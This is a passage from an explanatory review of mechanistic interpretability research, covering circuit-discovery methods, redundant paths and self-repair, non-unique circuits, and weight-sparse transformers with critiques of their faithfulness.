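The repeat circuit copied strings with 90 per cent accuracy, and the echo and swap circuits also copied well. The copy circuit could not do their tasks. It was the smallest of the ten, and most of its neurons were also in the others. These results fit the idea that the larger circuits contain a copying mechanism. However, circuits that shared more neurons did not reliably share more abilities. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more than most pairs, with 36 to 42 per cent of their combined neurons in common, yet they did worse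 on each other's tasks than several circuits with less overlap. Overlap varies even more widely in image classifiers, where *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports values from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent between category circuits.

The choice of what to measure mattered here too. When the copy circuit ran on swap inputs, its match with the full model was 0.64 over the whole output, because a swapped string is mostly the same as a copied one. At the positions where the two differ, the match was 0.01. The circuit was still copying, and Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that it keeps its original function even when the input contains an instruction to swap. The mean values that replaced some neurons could be part of the reason. The researchers kept the means from the copy data when they ran the circuit on swap inputs. Every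 input in the copy data contained the instruction to copy, so the replaced neurons may have continued to supply that instruction.

They also combined circuits by keeping every neuron in either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task, but their union did it with 78 per cent accuracy. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33 per cent on the shift task. Combining circuits could also lower accuracy. On the reverse task, the reverse circuit alone scored up to 96 per cent and the swap circuit 27 per cent, while their union scored 45 per cent. For neurons outside the union, they used the means of whichever circuit they listed first, so the result can depend on the order.

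Mondorf and colleagues see some modularity in these results, and describe the unions as gaining abilities that the separate circuits lacked. But the full model could already do echo, so adding enough of its neurons to a circuit, whichever they were, would eventually restore that ability. The comparison that Shi and colleagues use for single circuits would separate modularity from the effect of size. Here, it would test whether the repeat circuit gains more from the reverse circuit's neurons than from an equal number chosen at random.

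## Does a circuit that works alone show what the whole network does?

Suppose that a network receives an input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and sends a copy down each of two paths. Call the copies *a* and *b*. The network adds them and caps the sum at 1:

*y* = min(1, *a* + *b*)

The output always equals *x*. Zero ablation gives these results:

| Removed | Output when *x* = 0 | Output when *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
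| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Path *a* | 0 | 1 |
| Path *b* | 0 | 1 |
| Both paths | 0 | 0 |

Either path reproduces the network's output perfectly without the other, so each is a sufficient circuit, and neither contains anything unnecessary. One researcher might extract path *a* and another path *b*, and both would report a perfect minimal circuit, with no components in common. Removing one path at a time wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the output would stay the same each time, so neither path would seem to matter. The researchers would have to remove both paths to see that the network needs at least one of them.

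This result depends, as usual, on the choice of stand-in. If *b* takes its value from the opposite input, path *a* alone gives min(1, *x* + (1 − *x*)), which is 1 for both inputs. The test then rejects each single path and accepts only the pair. The pair describes the full network better, but this result comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing. Path *a* still carries the right value, but when *x* is 0 the false value on *b* makes the output 1.

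The network in this example is an OR gate, since its output is 1 if either copy is 1. Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate into a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, and tested three search methods on a prompt where both heads output 1. ACDC removed the first head it tested, so it found only the other. Subnetwork probing also found one head, but wrongly included several other nodes. The third method, which ranks heads by a gradient-based importance score, found neither. With both heads at 1, the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either head doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero.

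A search that starts with everything ablated and restores one component at a time would find both heads, because restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. But this search fails on an AND gate such as ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where restoring one input alone does nothing. Removing components works there, because losing either input drops the output to 0. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of gate a network contains has reason to search both by restoring and by removing components.

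Conmy and colleagues say that the problem with OR gates has many easy fixes, but they think it is more important to explain real language models, where it is less clear which improvements will help. They point out that scoring edges with gradients was very effective in practice even though it was no better at finding OR gates.

### Listing every explanation

Nobody can check how many circuits in a large network would pass a given test, but in a tiny network it is possible to list them all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues did this for toy networks. They found that several structurally different circuits could meet the field's usual criteria at the same time, as could several interpretations and several ways of aligning an algorithm with the network. For this reason, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit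 Analysis* calls the source of a network's behaviour non-identifiable, a term from statistics for a quantity that no amount of data could determine.

The two paths show how there can be several circuits, and a single circuit can also have several interpretations. For example, suppose a circuit computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its first hidden unit *h*₁ is 1 if at least one input is 1, its second hidden unit *h*₂ is 1 if both are, and the output is *h*₁ − *h*₂. One researcher says the last step computes "*h*₁ and not *h*₂". Another says it checks whether *h*₁ and *h*₂ differ. The two accounts predict different outputs only when *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 1, and no input can produce that combination, because whenever both inputs are 1, at least one is. If the researchers force the units into that state, the circuit outputs −1, which matches neither the first account's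 prediction of 0 nor the second's prediction of 1.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for where the network implements it, and they too can find more than one answer. If a network passes *x* unchanged through two layers in a row, the variable "the value of *x*" fits either layer equally well. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because the two layers are successive stages of one route.

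Swapping values between runs tests the two parallel paths better than an isolated run does. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that path *a* alone carries *x* to the output. Copying *a* from a run with *x* = 0 into a run with *x* = 1 should then give an output of 0, but path *b* keeps the output at 1. Copying both *a* and *b* always gives the predicted output. Swapping therefore shows that both paths carry *x*, whereas either path alone would pass an isolated test with zero ablation.

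### The logic-gate networks

A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, by an author who posts as unruly abstractions, also tries every circuit in small networks trained on logic gates. The main example learns XOR and has two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its ten connections can be switched on and off in 1,024 ways. The author grouped the circuits by which neurons they kept and at first considered only the circuit with the most connections in each group.

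Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Many of these sets were not nested inside one another, so there was no single innermost set to choose. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections didn't work either, because some circuits had the same number of connections in different places.

The author then compared outputs on a wider range of inputs. With random noise added to the inputs, every circuit sometimes disagreed with the full network, but the two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44, were still hard to tell apart. Scaling up the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), didn't distinguish them either. When the author trained the network again with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but the tests ranked them inconsistently. Circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on larger ones. Some circuits even outperformed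 the full network on noisy inputs.

Changing values inside the networks helped a little in telling the circuits apart. When neurons shared by the circuit and the full network took new values within their normal range, circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did. Tests with extreme values revealed very little, since nearly all the circuits passed, probably because the neurons' response flattens out at the extremes.

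The author also changed neurons outside the circuit, which shouldn't matter if the circuit is a complete explanation. Setting them to normal values had little effect on either candidate, but extreme values broke every circuit. The author concludes, correctly, that the boundary of the circuit "leaks". This is only weak evidence against the circuits as accounts of normal behaviour, because the full network never produces those extreme values. Godefroid's warning about running code on invented inputs applies here too.

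The fourth entry, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. It combines activations from two different inputs and scores each circuit on four properties:

| Property | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's original values bring back the behaviour when the environment is different |
| Necessity | The behaviour disappears when the circuit's values change |
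| Completeness | The environment's original values can't bring back the behaviour without the circuit |
| Independence | The behaviour survives when the environment's values change |

Sufficiency and independence sound almost identical, but the experimenter tests them by changing different activations. The experimenter overwrites activations inside the circuit to test the first two properties and activations outside it to test the other two. Activations that aren't overwritten can still respond to the new values.

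Several circuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence. But all of its leading variants, which connect the same neurons differently, matched it on every measure. The tests had identified a set of neurons but not how they work together, and the author suspects that further progress will require studying the weights instead of the activations.

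This is a single tiny network whose function is known but whose correct circuit is not. A compiler such as Tracr builds a known circuit into a network, but training provides no known circuit to check against. The tests favour Circuit 34, but that does not prove it is correct. The more useful result is that the decisive tests intervened on the rest of the network, which is also where the missing half of the two-path example lies.

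### Does the circuit have to be unique?

One response is to require more of a circuit than working alone. In the two-path network, it is enough to also require that the rest of the network can't do the job without the circuit. Path *a* fails this test because path *b* still outputs *x*, but the two paths together pass. The localisation test that Shi and colleagues proposed would make the same distinction. Stronger criteria can reduce the number of candidates but may still leave more than one, as the variants of circuit 34 show.

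Someone who only wants to predict the output of the two-path network doesn't need a unique circuit, because either path works as long as the two agree. But if path *a* fails on long inputs and path *b* doesn't, a researcher who extracted path *a* will predict failures that never happen in the full network.

Controlling the network requires more than predicting its behaviour. Suppose *y* = 1 means the network does something harmful, and a researcher wants to prevent it. Removing path *a* won't prevent it, even though path *a* is a perfect circuit by the usual standard. The researcher needs to find everything that can produce the behaviour, but doesn't need a unique circuit.

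Understanding the network requires knowing which components it uses, and part of the difficulty comes from asking for a minimal circuit. In the example, the network sends the same information along two paths, and either is enough, so there are two minimal circuits. The correct description of the whole network includes both paths, but requiring the smallest circuit makes the researcher leave out this redundancy, which is part of how the network works.

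### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same ambiguity in real language models. The task is to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appeared in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens by their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

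The circuits differed by frequency band, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, but the models appear to copy rare and common words with the same machinery. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance by itself. Internal values from one band could also replace those from another. Even repeated searches within a single band produced different circuits, with no sign that they computed anything different. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

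A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised mapping. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the researchers' procedure then detected differences in both structure and function. On the copying task itself, the transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

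The researchers did not analyze token positions separately, so they could have missed an edge that carries different information at different positions. In another circuit, the docstring circuit, one head does two different jobs at different positions, and Conmy and colleagues note that their version of ACDC can't tell the two jobs apart.

The way researchers run a circuit can hide this sort of result. Many tests keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one. On the copying task, this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues had found a similar problem with the indirect-object circuit, though there ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes.

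The researchers conclude that search algorithms return one of a class of interchangeable circuits instead of recovering one true mechanism. Their evidence is good, but the circuits differ less than a reader might expect from the number 75. If a shared core produces nearly all of the behavior, much of the variation comes from edges that have little effect. The circuits therefore differ much less than in the two-path case, where they have no overlap.

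The distinction matters for their advice to repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select. This should remove edges that get in by chance, but it can fail when paths are redundant. If each run picks path *a* or path *b* at random, each path appears in about half of the runs, and a majority vote could drop either one. If ACDC always tests path *a* first, every run will remove it and keep path *b*, so the runs will agree perfectly even though they all miss path *a*.

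### Self-repair

In the two-path network, the second path does the same thing whether or not the first is there. In real networks, the remaining components can change what they do when one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

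A layer's direct effect is how much its output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer without passing through later layers. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets everything after it respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

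When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when there was less to counteract. If a head adds 4 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 2, removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 2 and the head looks half as important as its direct effect suggests.

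This model was trained without dropout (switching components off at random during training) or anything similar. Such training teaches some networks to cope with missing components, but it can't explain why this one does.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The measure comes from comparing two changes after a resample ablation:

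self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If the head's direct effect falls by 3 but the logit falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged this for each head over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers had substantial self-repair, though it was imperfect.

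This included heads in the last layer, which have no later attention head or MLP to compensate for their removal. But the final rescaling of the residual stream can produce some repair by itself. Suppose the stream is 8 in the direction of the right answer and 6 in a perpendicular direction, so its length is 10 and the rescaled value for the answer is 0.8. A head that contributed 3.5 of the 8 has a direct effect of 0.35. Without the head, the stream is 4.5 and 6, its length is 7.5, and the rescaled value is 0.6. The value falls by 0.2 instead of 0.35 because what remains is divided by a smaller number, not because any component has learned to act as a backup.

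Self-repair affects an isolated run differently from a test that removes one component. Consider a network with a main component *p* and a backup *q*:

*p* = *x*, *q* = ReLU(*x* − *p*), *y* = *p* + *q*

Here *x* is again 0 or 1. The backup responds only to whatever the main component fails to supply, which is normally nothing.

| Intervention | *p* writes | *q* writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
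| None | *x* | 0 | *x* |
| Remove *p* | 0 | *x* | *x* |
| Remove *q* | *x* | 0 | *x* |
| Remove *p* and hold *q* at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main component produces all of the intact network's output, but a test of necessity misses it because removing it changes nothing. The backup contributes nothing in the intact network, yet it reproduces the network's output perfectly when run alone, so a circuit containing only the backup would pass an isolation test. The last row shows how to avoid missing the main component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this method to score the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small.

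An isolated run has the advantage that nothing outside the circuit can make up for a component the researcher wrongly left out, because everything outside is ablated. Compensation can only come from components inside the circuit or from the rescaling. To detect it, the researcher can compare what each kept component writes in the isolated run with what it writes on the same input in the full network. In the example, when *x* is 1, *q* writes 1 in one and 0 in the other, so this comparison reveals the compensation, while comparing only the final outputs would not.

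Whether a circuit should include backups depends on what it is supposed to explain. Researchers can leave them out when explaining normal operation, but have to include them when working out how to stop the behaviour, because removing the main components alone won't be enough. They can't answer both questions with a single figure for how much of the behaviour survives.

### Did the search build the behaviour?

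A sufficiently flexible search can find a circuit that performs a behaviour even in a network that doesn't. For example, a network might add up the outputs of four parallel units that multiply *x* by 0.62, −0.35, 0.43 and −0.91. The full network computes −0.21*x*, but someone looking for a circuit that computes 0.7*x* can get one by deleting the last unit, since 0.62 − 0.35 + 0.43 = 0.70. The weights could have been picked at random, because the behaviour came from the choice of which ones to keep.

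A larger network has more combinations of weights to choose from, so it is easier to find a subnetwork that comes close to the search target. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues found that large networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks that perform well on real tasks. Learning a mask, which selects the weights to keep, is in effect a way of training the network. Conmy and colleagues cite this work as a reason to worry that a subnetwork may not reflect the reasoning behind a model's predictions.

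They tested their own methods for this problem using what they call reset networks. The original network was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, and the task was induction. To reset it, they shuffled the query, key and value weights within each layer. This disrupts what the network has learned but preserves many general properties of its activations, such as their average size. They then searched the reset network for a circuit that matched the trained network's predictions. If the search succeeds, it must have created the behaviour, because the reset network doesn't have it.

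All the methods matched the trained model's predictions much more closely when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one, so they all made some use of what the trained network had learned. But subnetwork probing and the gradient-based ranking could also improve the match in the reset network with zero ablation, and subnetwork probing could do so to some extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

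A search over smaller components has more possible circuits to choose from. ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges for the dates task, and there are about 2^700 ways to choose that many. A mask over the model's more than 100 million individual weights has over 2^100,000,000 possible settings, which gives a search far more ways to assemble a new function out of unrelated parts. This is a reason to be more suspicious of a circuit made of individual weights than of one made of a few whole heads, even if both match the model equally well.

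Testing on new sentences reduces the risk that the mask only fits the examples used to find it. But the search may still have built the function rather than found it in the network, since a built function can also work on new inputs. The circuit that computes 0.7*x* does so for every value of *x*, including values not used to choose the weights.

The reset test is also limited because it evaluates the search method and not the particular circuit. A method might find nothing in a shuffled network and still select an unused route in a trained one, such as the backup *q*. The weights of *q* come from training, so shuffling them would destroy it, and the method would pass the test while giving the wrong account of the intact network.

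The circuit therefore has to be checked against the full model while it runs normally. Mathwin and colleagues did this in an early project with ACDC, which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the circuit, information about the name appeared to travel through the word "is" before reaching the end of the sentence. The researchers then ran the model with nothing ablated and found attention patterns consistent with this route: two middle-layer heads attended from "is" to the name, and two later heads attended to "is". These patterns show that the route exists in the intact model but not what information passes along it, so the researchers also replaced activations along particular paths to see how the answer changed.

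## Can networks be made to separate into clean circuits?

Cutting out a circuit would be easier if each part of a network had one job. In an ordinary dense network most parts have several, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose that a layer passes on only two numbers, or channels, and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept in the input | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
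|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 1 | 0 |
| Quotation mark | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Digit | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect quotation marks by adding −0.5 times channel 1 to 0.87 times channel 2 and applying a ReLU. The sum is about 1 for a quotation mark and about −0.5 for a bracket or a digit, which the ReLU turns into 0. The detector is reliable as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

An accurate circuit for quotation marks alone needs channels 1 and 2. Setting channel 2 to zero makes quotation marks and digits both produce 0.25, which makes them indistinguishable. Setting channel 1 to zero weakens the signal for quotation marks from 1 to about 0.75. The circuit for digits needs the same two channels, and the circuit for brackets needs channel 1. The three circuits do different things but overlap almost completely, and no mask over the channels can separate them.

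Researchers have tried to make networks separate into clean circuits by training networks with few connections from the start, and by rewriting the weights of existing networks in terms of simpler parts.

### Training with few connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training began with a dense network, and the number of weights kept fell steadily over the first half. They left each neuron at least four weights so that none would lose all its connections. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

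A typical model had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and each neuron in a dense network of that width would read all 2,048. A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept spread over hundreds of channels, so training favours giving the concept its own channel. In a forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that interactions really are sparse, but comes "at a terrible cost" because the models are so expensive to train.

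The researchers wrote 20 simple Python tasks for the models. One is to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. A third is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines what code should follow.

For each task, they learned a mask over individual neurons and channels and replaced the activation of each one outside the mask with its mean over the pretraining data, which is a harder test than using the mean over the task. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). After pruning, they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits, because pruned models were often poorly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this correction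 is principled in general.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar performance on the pretraining data. To test whether each circuit was necessary for its task, the researchers ablated it and left the rest of the model running. This badly damaged performance on the task, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage.

The comparison with dense models depends on using single neurons and channels as components. If a dense model spreads a concept over many channels, its circuit will look large even if the underlying computation is simple. Dense models' disadvantage may also be smaller than it looks, since Arora and colleagues found compact circuits of neurons in ordinary dense models by choosing the right values in each MLP and a good method for scoring them.

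### Closing a string

The simplest circuit closes strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In a call such as `print("` or `print('`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`. The model has to retain which one it was until the string ends.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds positively to both single and double quote tokens, so it detects that a string has begun. A second neuron is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote, so it records the type. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote, which has a strong key, and copies its type. The model predicts a double quote if the copied value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

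A person can check each step of this account. For example, the head's query appears to be constant, meaning that the head searches for an opening quote at every token, whether or not one is relevant. To test this, the researchers fixed the query at a constant over the whole pretraining distribution. The average loss per token rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The constant query is therefore a good approximation, but it loses nearly a fifth of what the head contributes.

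### A circuit that predicts mistakes

The bracket-counting circuit led to more surprising predictions. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to a single residual channel. A later head compares this value with a threshold to choose between one closing bracket and two.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. If an opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1. A nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the flat list. If the model works this way, it should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Extra opening brackets earlier in the text should also make it mistake flat lists for nested ones.

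Both predictions held in the unpruned model. When the researchers put misleading brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with only one bracket. The errors followed the value in the depth channel. This is much stronger evidence than a good score for the isolated circuit, because the researchers used the circuit to find failures that the mask had not been trained to reproduce.

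Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. Dense models may use a similar average, but other ways of counting might also fail on long lists, so these mistakes don't show that dense models contain the same circuit.

The published bracket circuit is less complete than the one for strings. It shows six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Some of the omitted parts amplify the depth signal, and the researchers left them out after scaling up the original signal to compensate. They checked one such step by replacing the amplifying layer's contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of the earlier layer's contribution. The loss on pretraining data rose by 0.0007 per token,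 compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They warn that rescaling is powerful enough to hide superposition if used freely.

The researchers can only partly interpret the circuit that tracks a variable's type. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a set or a string. When the name comes up again, a later head uses it to find that place and copy the type. The seven attention channels that do this have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers say they may be hard to understand without data from the task.

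### Cost and the authors' own doubts

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips do most of their arithmetic on regular blocks of numbers, and a matrix with scattered zeros doesn't fit into them. On an H100, the units that multiply dense blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

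Making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the team struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think training a leading commercial model this way is infeasible.

They also acknowledge that their circuits would fail the stricter test of causal scrubbing. Values with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable in some tasks but not all. In early experiments, mean ablation was also a much easier test to pass than giving the supposedly irrelevant components random values from ordinary text.

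They argue that mean-ablating a component the circuit depends on should usually harm the circuit, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also prefer mean ablation to swapping activations between paired prompts. In the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping would leave the name intact and hide the need for the part that copies it. These arguments make sense for a circuit that someone proposes in advance. They are weaker when an optimiser tries many combinations of removals and keeps whichever scores best, because it will find the rare combination that helps.

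### Readable but wrong

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested whether this happens by training two-layer sparse models on simple stories and extracting circuits for three tasks: completing "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", a simplified indirect-object task with "him" and "her", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The original result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks, and two of the three did on the third. The circuits also looked readable.

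Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense version of the first task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method does respond to what the model has learned. Even so, 30 nodes is a very small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues had run a similar test, but they shuffled the weights instead of changing the task.

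Circuits for the real tasks could be wrong too. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The extracted circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right pronoun because its remaining value channels were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. If a name contributes 6 and the other five words contribute 0, the uniform average is 1, which is enough to identify the gender. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, even though finding it is crucial to how the model works.

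Some nodes also had a different meaning in the isolated circuit than in the full model. In one circuit for the indirect-object task, a node was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. A node in the question circuit separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Comparing the isolated circuit with the full model would reveal a backup component at work, and here it shows that inferring a node's role from an isolated run can be misleading.

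In the last test, a prompt such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" should end with "her", matching the first name. Every training prompt contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. On new prompts where both names had the same gender, many of the 77 circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer, so they had learned the rule about the second name. The full model was right on 81 per cent of these prompts, compared with 89 per cent of the ordinary ones, so it must mostly have used the first name. Repeated searches for copying circuits in the Pythia models had also returned different edges, but those circuits behaved alike, whereas these behaved in opposite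 ways despite equally good scores.

Drori traces some of this to layer normalisation. A pruned model writes less to the residual stream, so the final rescaling multiplies what is left by a larger factor. This can make a few nodes look sufficient even though each contributes only a little to the right answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. They did better on the same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024. Drori suspects this difference may come from luck in the settings, which were tuned once for each model.

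Drori replaced missing values with zeros instead of the means used in the original experiments, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter was surprised that zeros had given smaller circuits, and said that similar experiments had generally found the opposite. The tests therefore don't show that the published OpenAI circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit also has support from predictions about the full model, which cheating during pruning could not have produced.

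The 16-fold difference in size is more open to doubt, because it is based entirely on circuits that a search optimised for small size and low loss. Drori argues that the pruning method is flawed and that sparse training itself remains untested, and proposes repeating the comparison with a method that selects for faithfulness. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, still describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor".

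### Letting an adversary choose

In another reply, a developer of parameter decomposition, a way of splitting up a model's weights, reported the same problem in graphs made with that method. In a large network, a search can find nodes to ablate whose effects cancel to leave almost any desired result. The network whose units multiply *x* by 0.62, −0.35, 0.43 and −0.91 is a small example, since deleting the last unit changes its output from −0.21*x* to 0.70*x*.

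The commenter's solution is to let an adversary control the nodes outside the circuit. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and the adversary, a second optimisation, restores some of the others and ablates the rest in whatever combination maximises the loss. If the kept nodes are sufficient, it shouldn't matter whether the others are present. In the example, the adversary restores the last unit, the output returns to −0.21*x*, and the supposed circuit for 0.70*x* fails. Without limits, the adversary will break good circuits by exploiting random noise, so the commenter restricts it to a single pattern of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

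Letting an adversary restore ablated components improves on ablating everything at once, but it doesn't reveal redundancy. In the network that sends *x* along two paths and caps the sum at 1, path *a* gives the right output whether or not the adversary restores path *b*. A backup component also passes, because it turns off when the adversary restores the main component. The test detects circuits that depend on removing something, but one of several routes can still pass as if it were the only one.

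Another objection in the comments was that searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, and it can still be worth asking what that screw is for. This is a fair warning against dismissing every extracted circuit. But finding a screw this way doesn't show that anyone made it to be a screw, and the claim about a trained network is that training formed the circuit to serve its function.

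### Can someone explain a single weight?

Researchers can also avoid a misleading search by not cutting out a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model and tried to describe the text on which each weight mattered.

For each weight, their program compares the model's predictions with and without it at every position in a body of text. It gives a language model the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total change, and the language model writes 100 short Python functions as attempts to identify when the weight matters. One successful function only checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

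To score a function, the program keeps the weight only at positions where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false. Suppose the loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.01, those positions recover 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.08, those positions recover 20 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and a weight needs 0.75 to pass. The function must also be true at no more than half of all positions, since otherwise a function that is always true would pass.

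Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one of the OpenAI models, a sparse and a dense model of Drori's, and the dense model Pythia-70M. The strictest measure requires a good average score over ten further samples of text. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
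| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which is higher than the strictest results. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

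The difference between sparse and dense models is convincing, and pruning can't have created it because the network stays intact apart from one weight. This difference supports the idea that sparse training gives weights more specific roles. But most non-zero weights failed the test even in the best model, and a successful function describes when a weight matters, not what it does. The functions can also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as being inside an open string. The test therefore misses some of the roles that a circuit would reveal, and the true share of understandable weights may be higher.

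The successful cases add detail to what researchers can learn from neurons. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The program found a separate description for each weight, including "one-digit numbers", "two-digit numbers" and "three-digit numbers".

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models are of limited use if large ones are too expensive to train, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are linear maps that translate each model's residual stream into the other's at every layer. Training rewards translations that match the other model's activations, as well as hybrids that work, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

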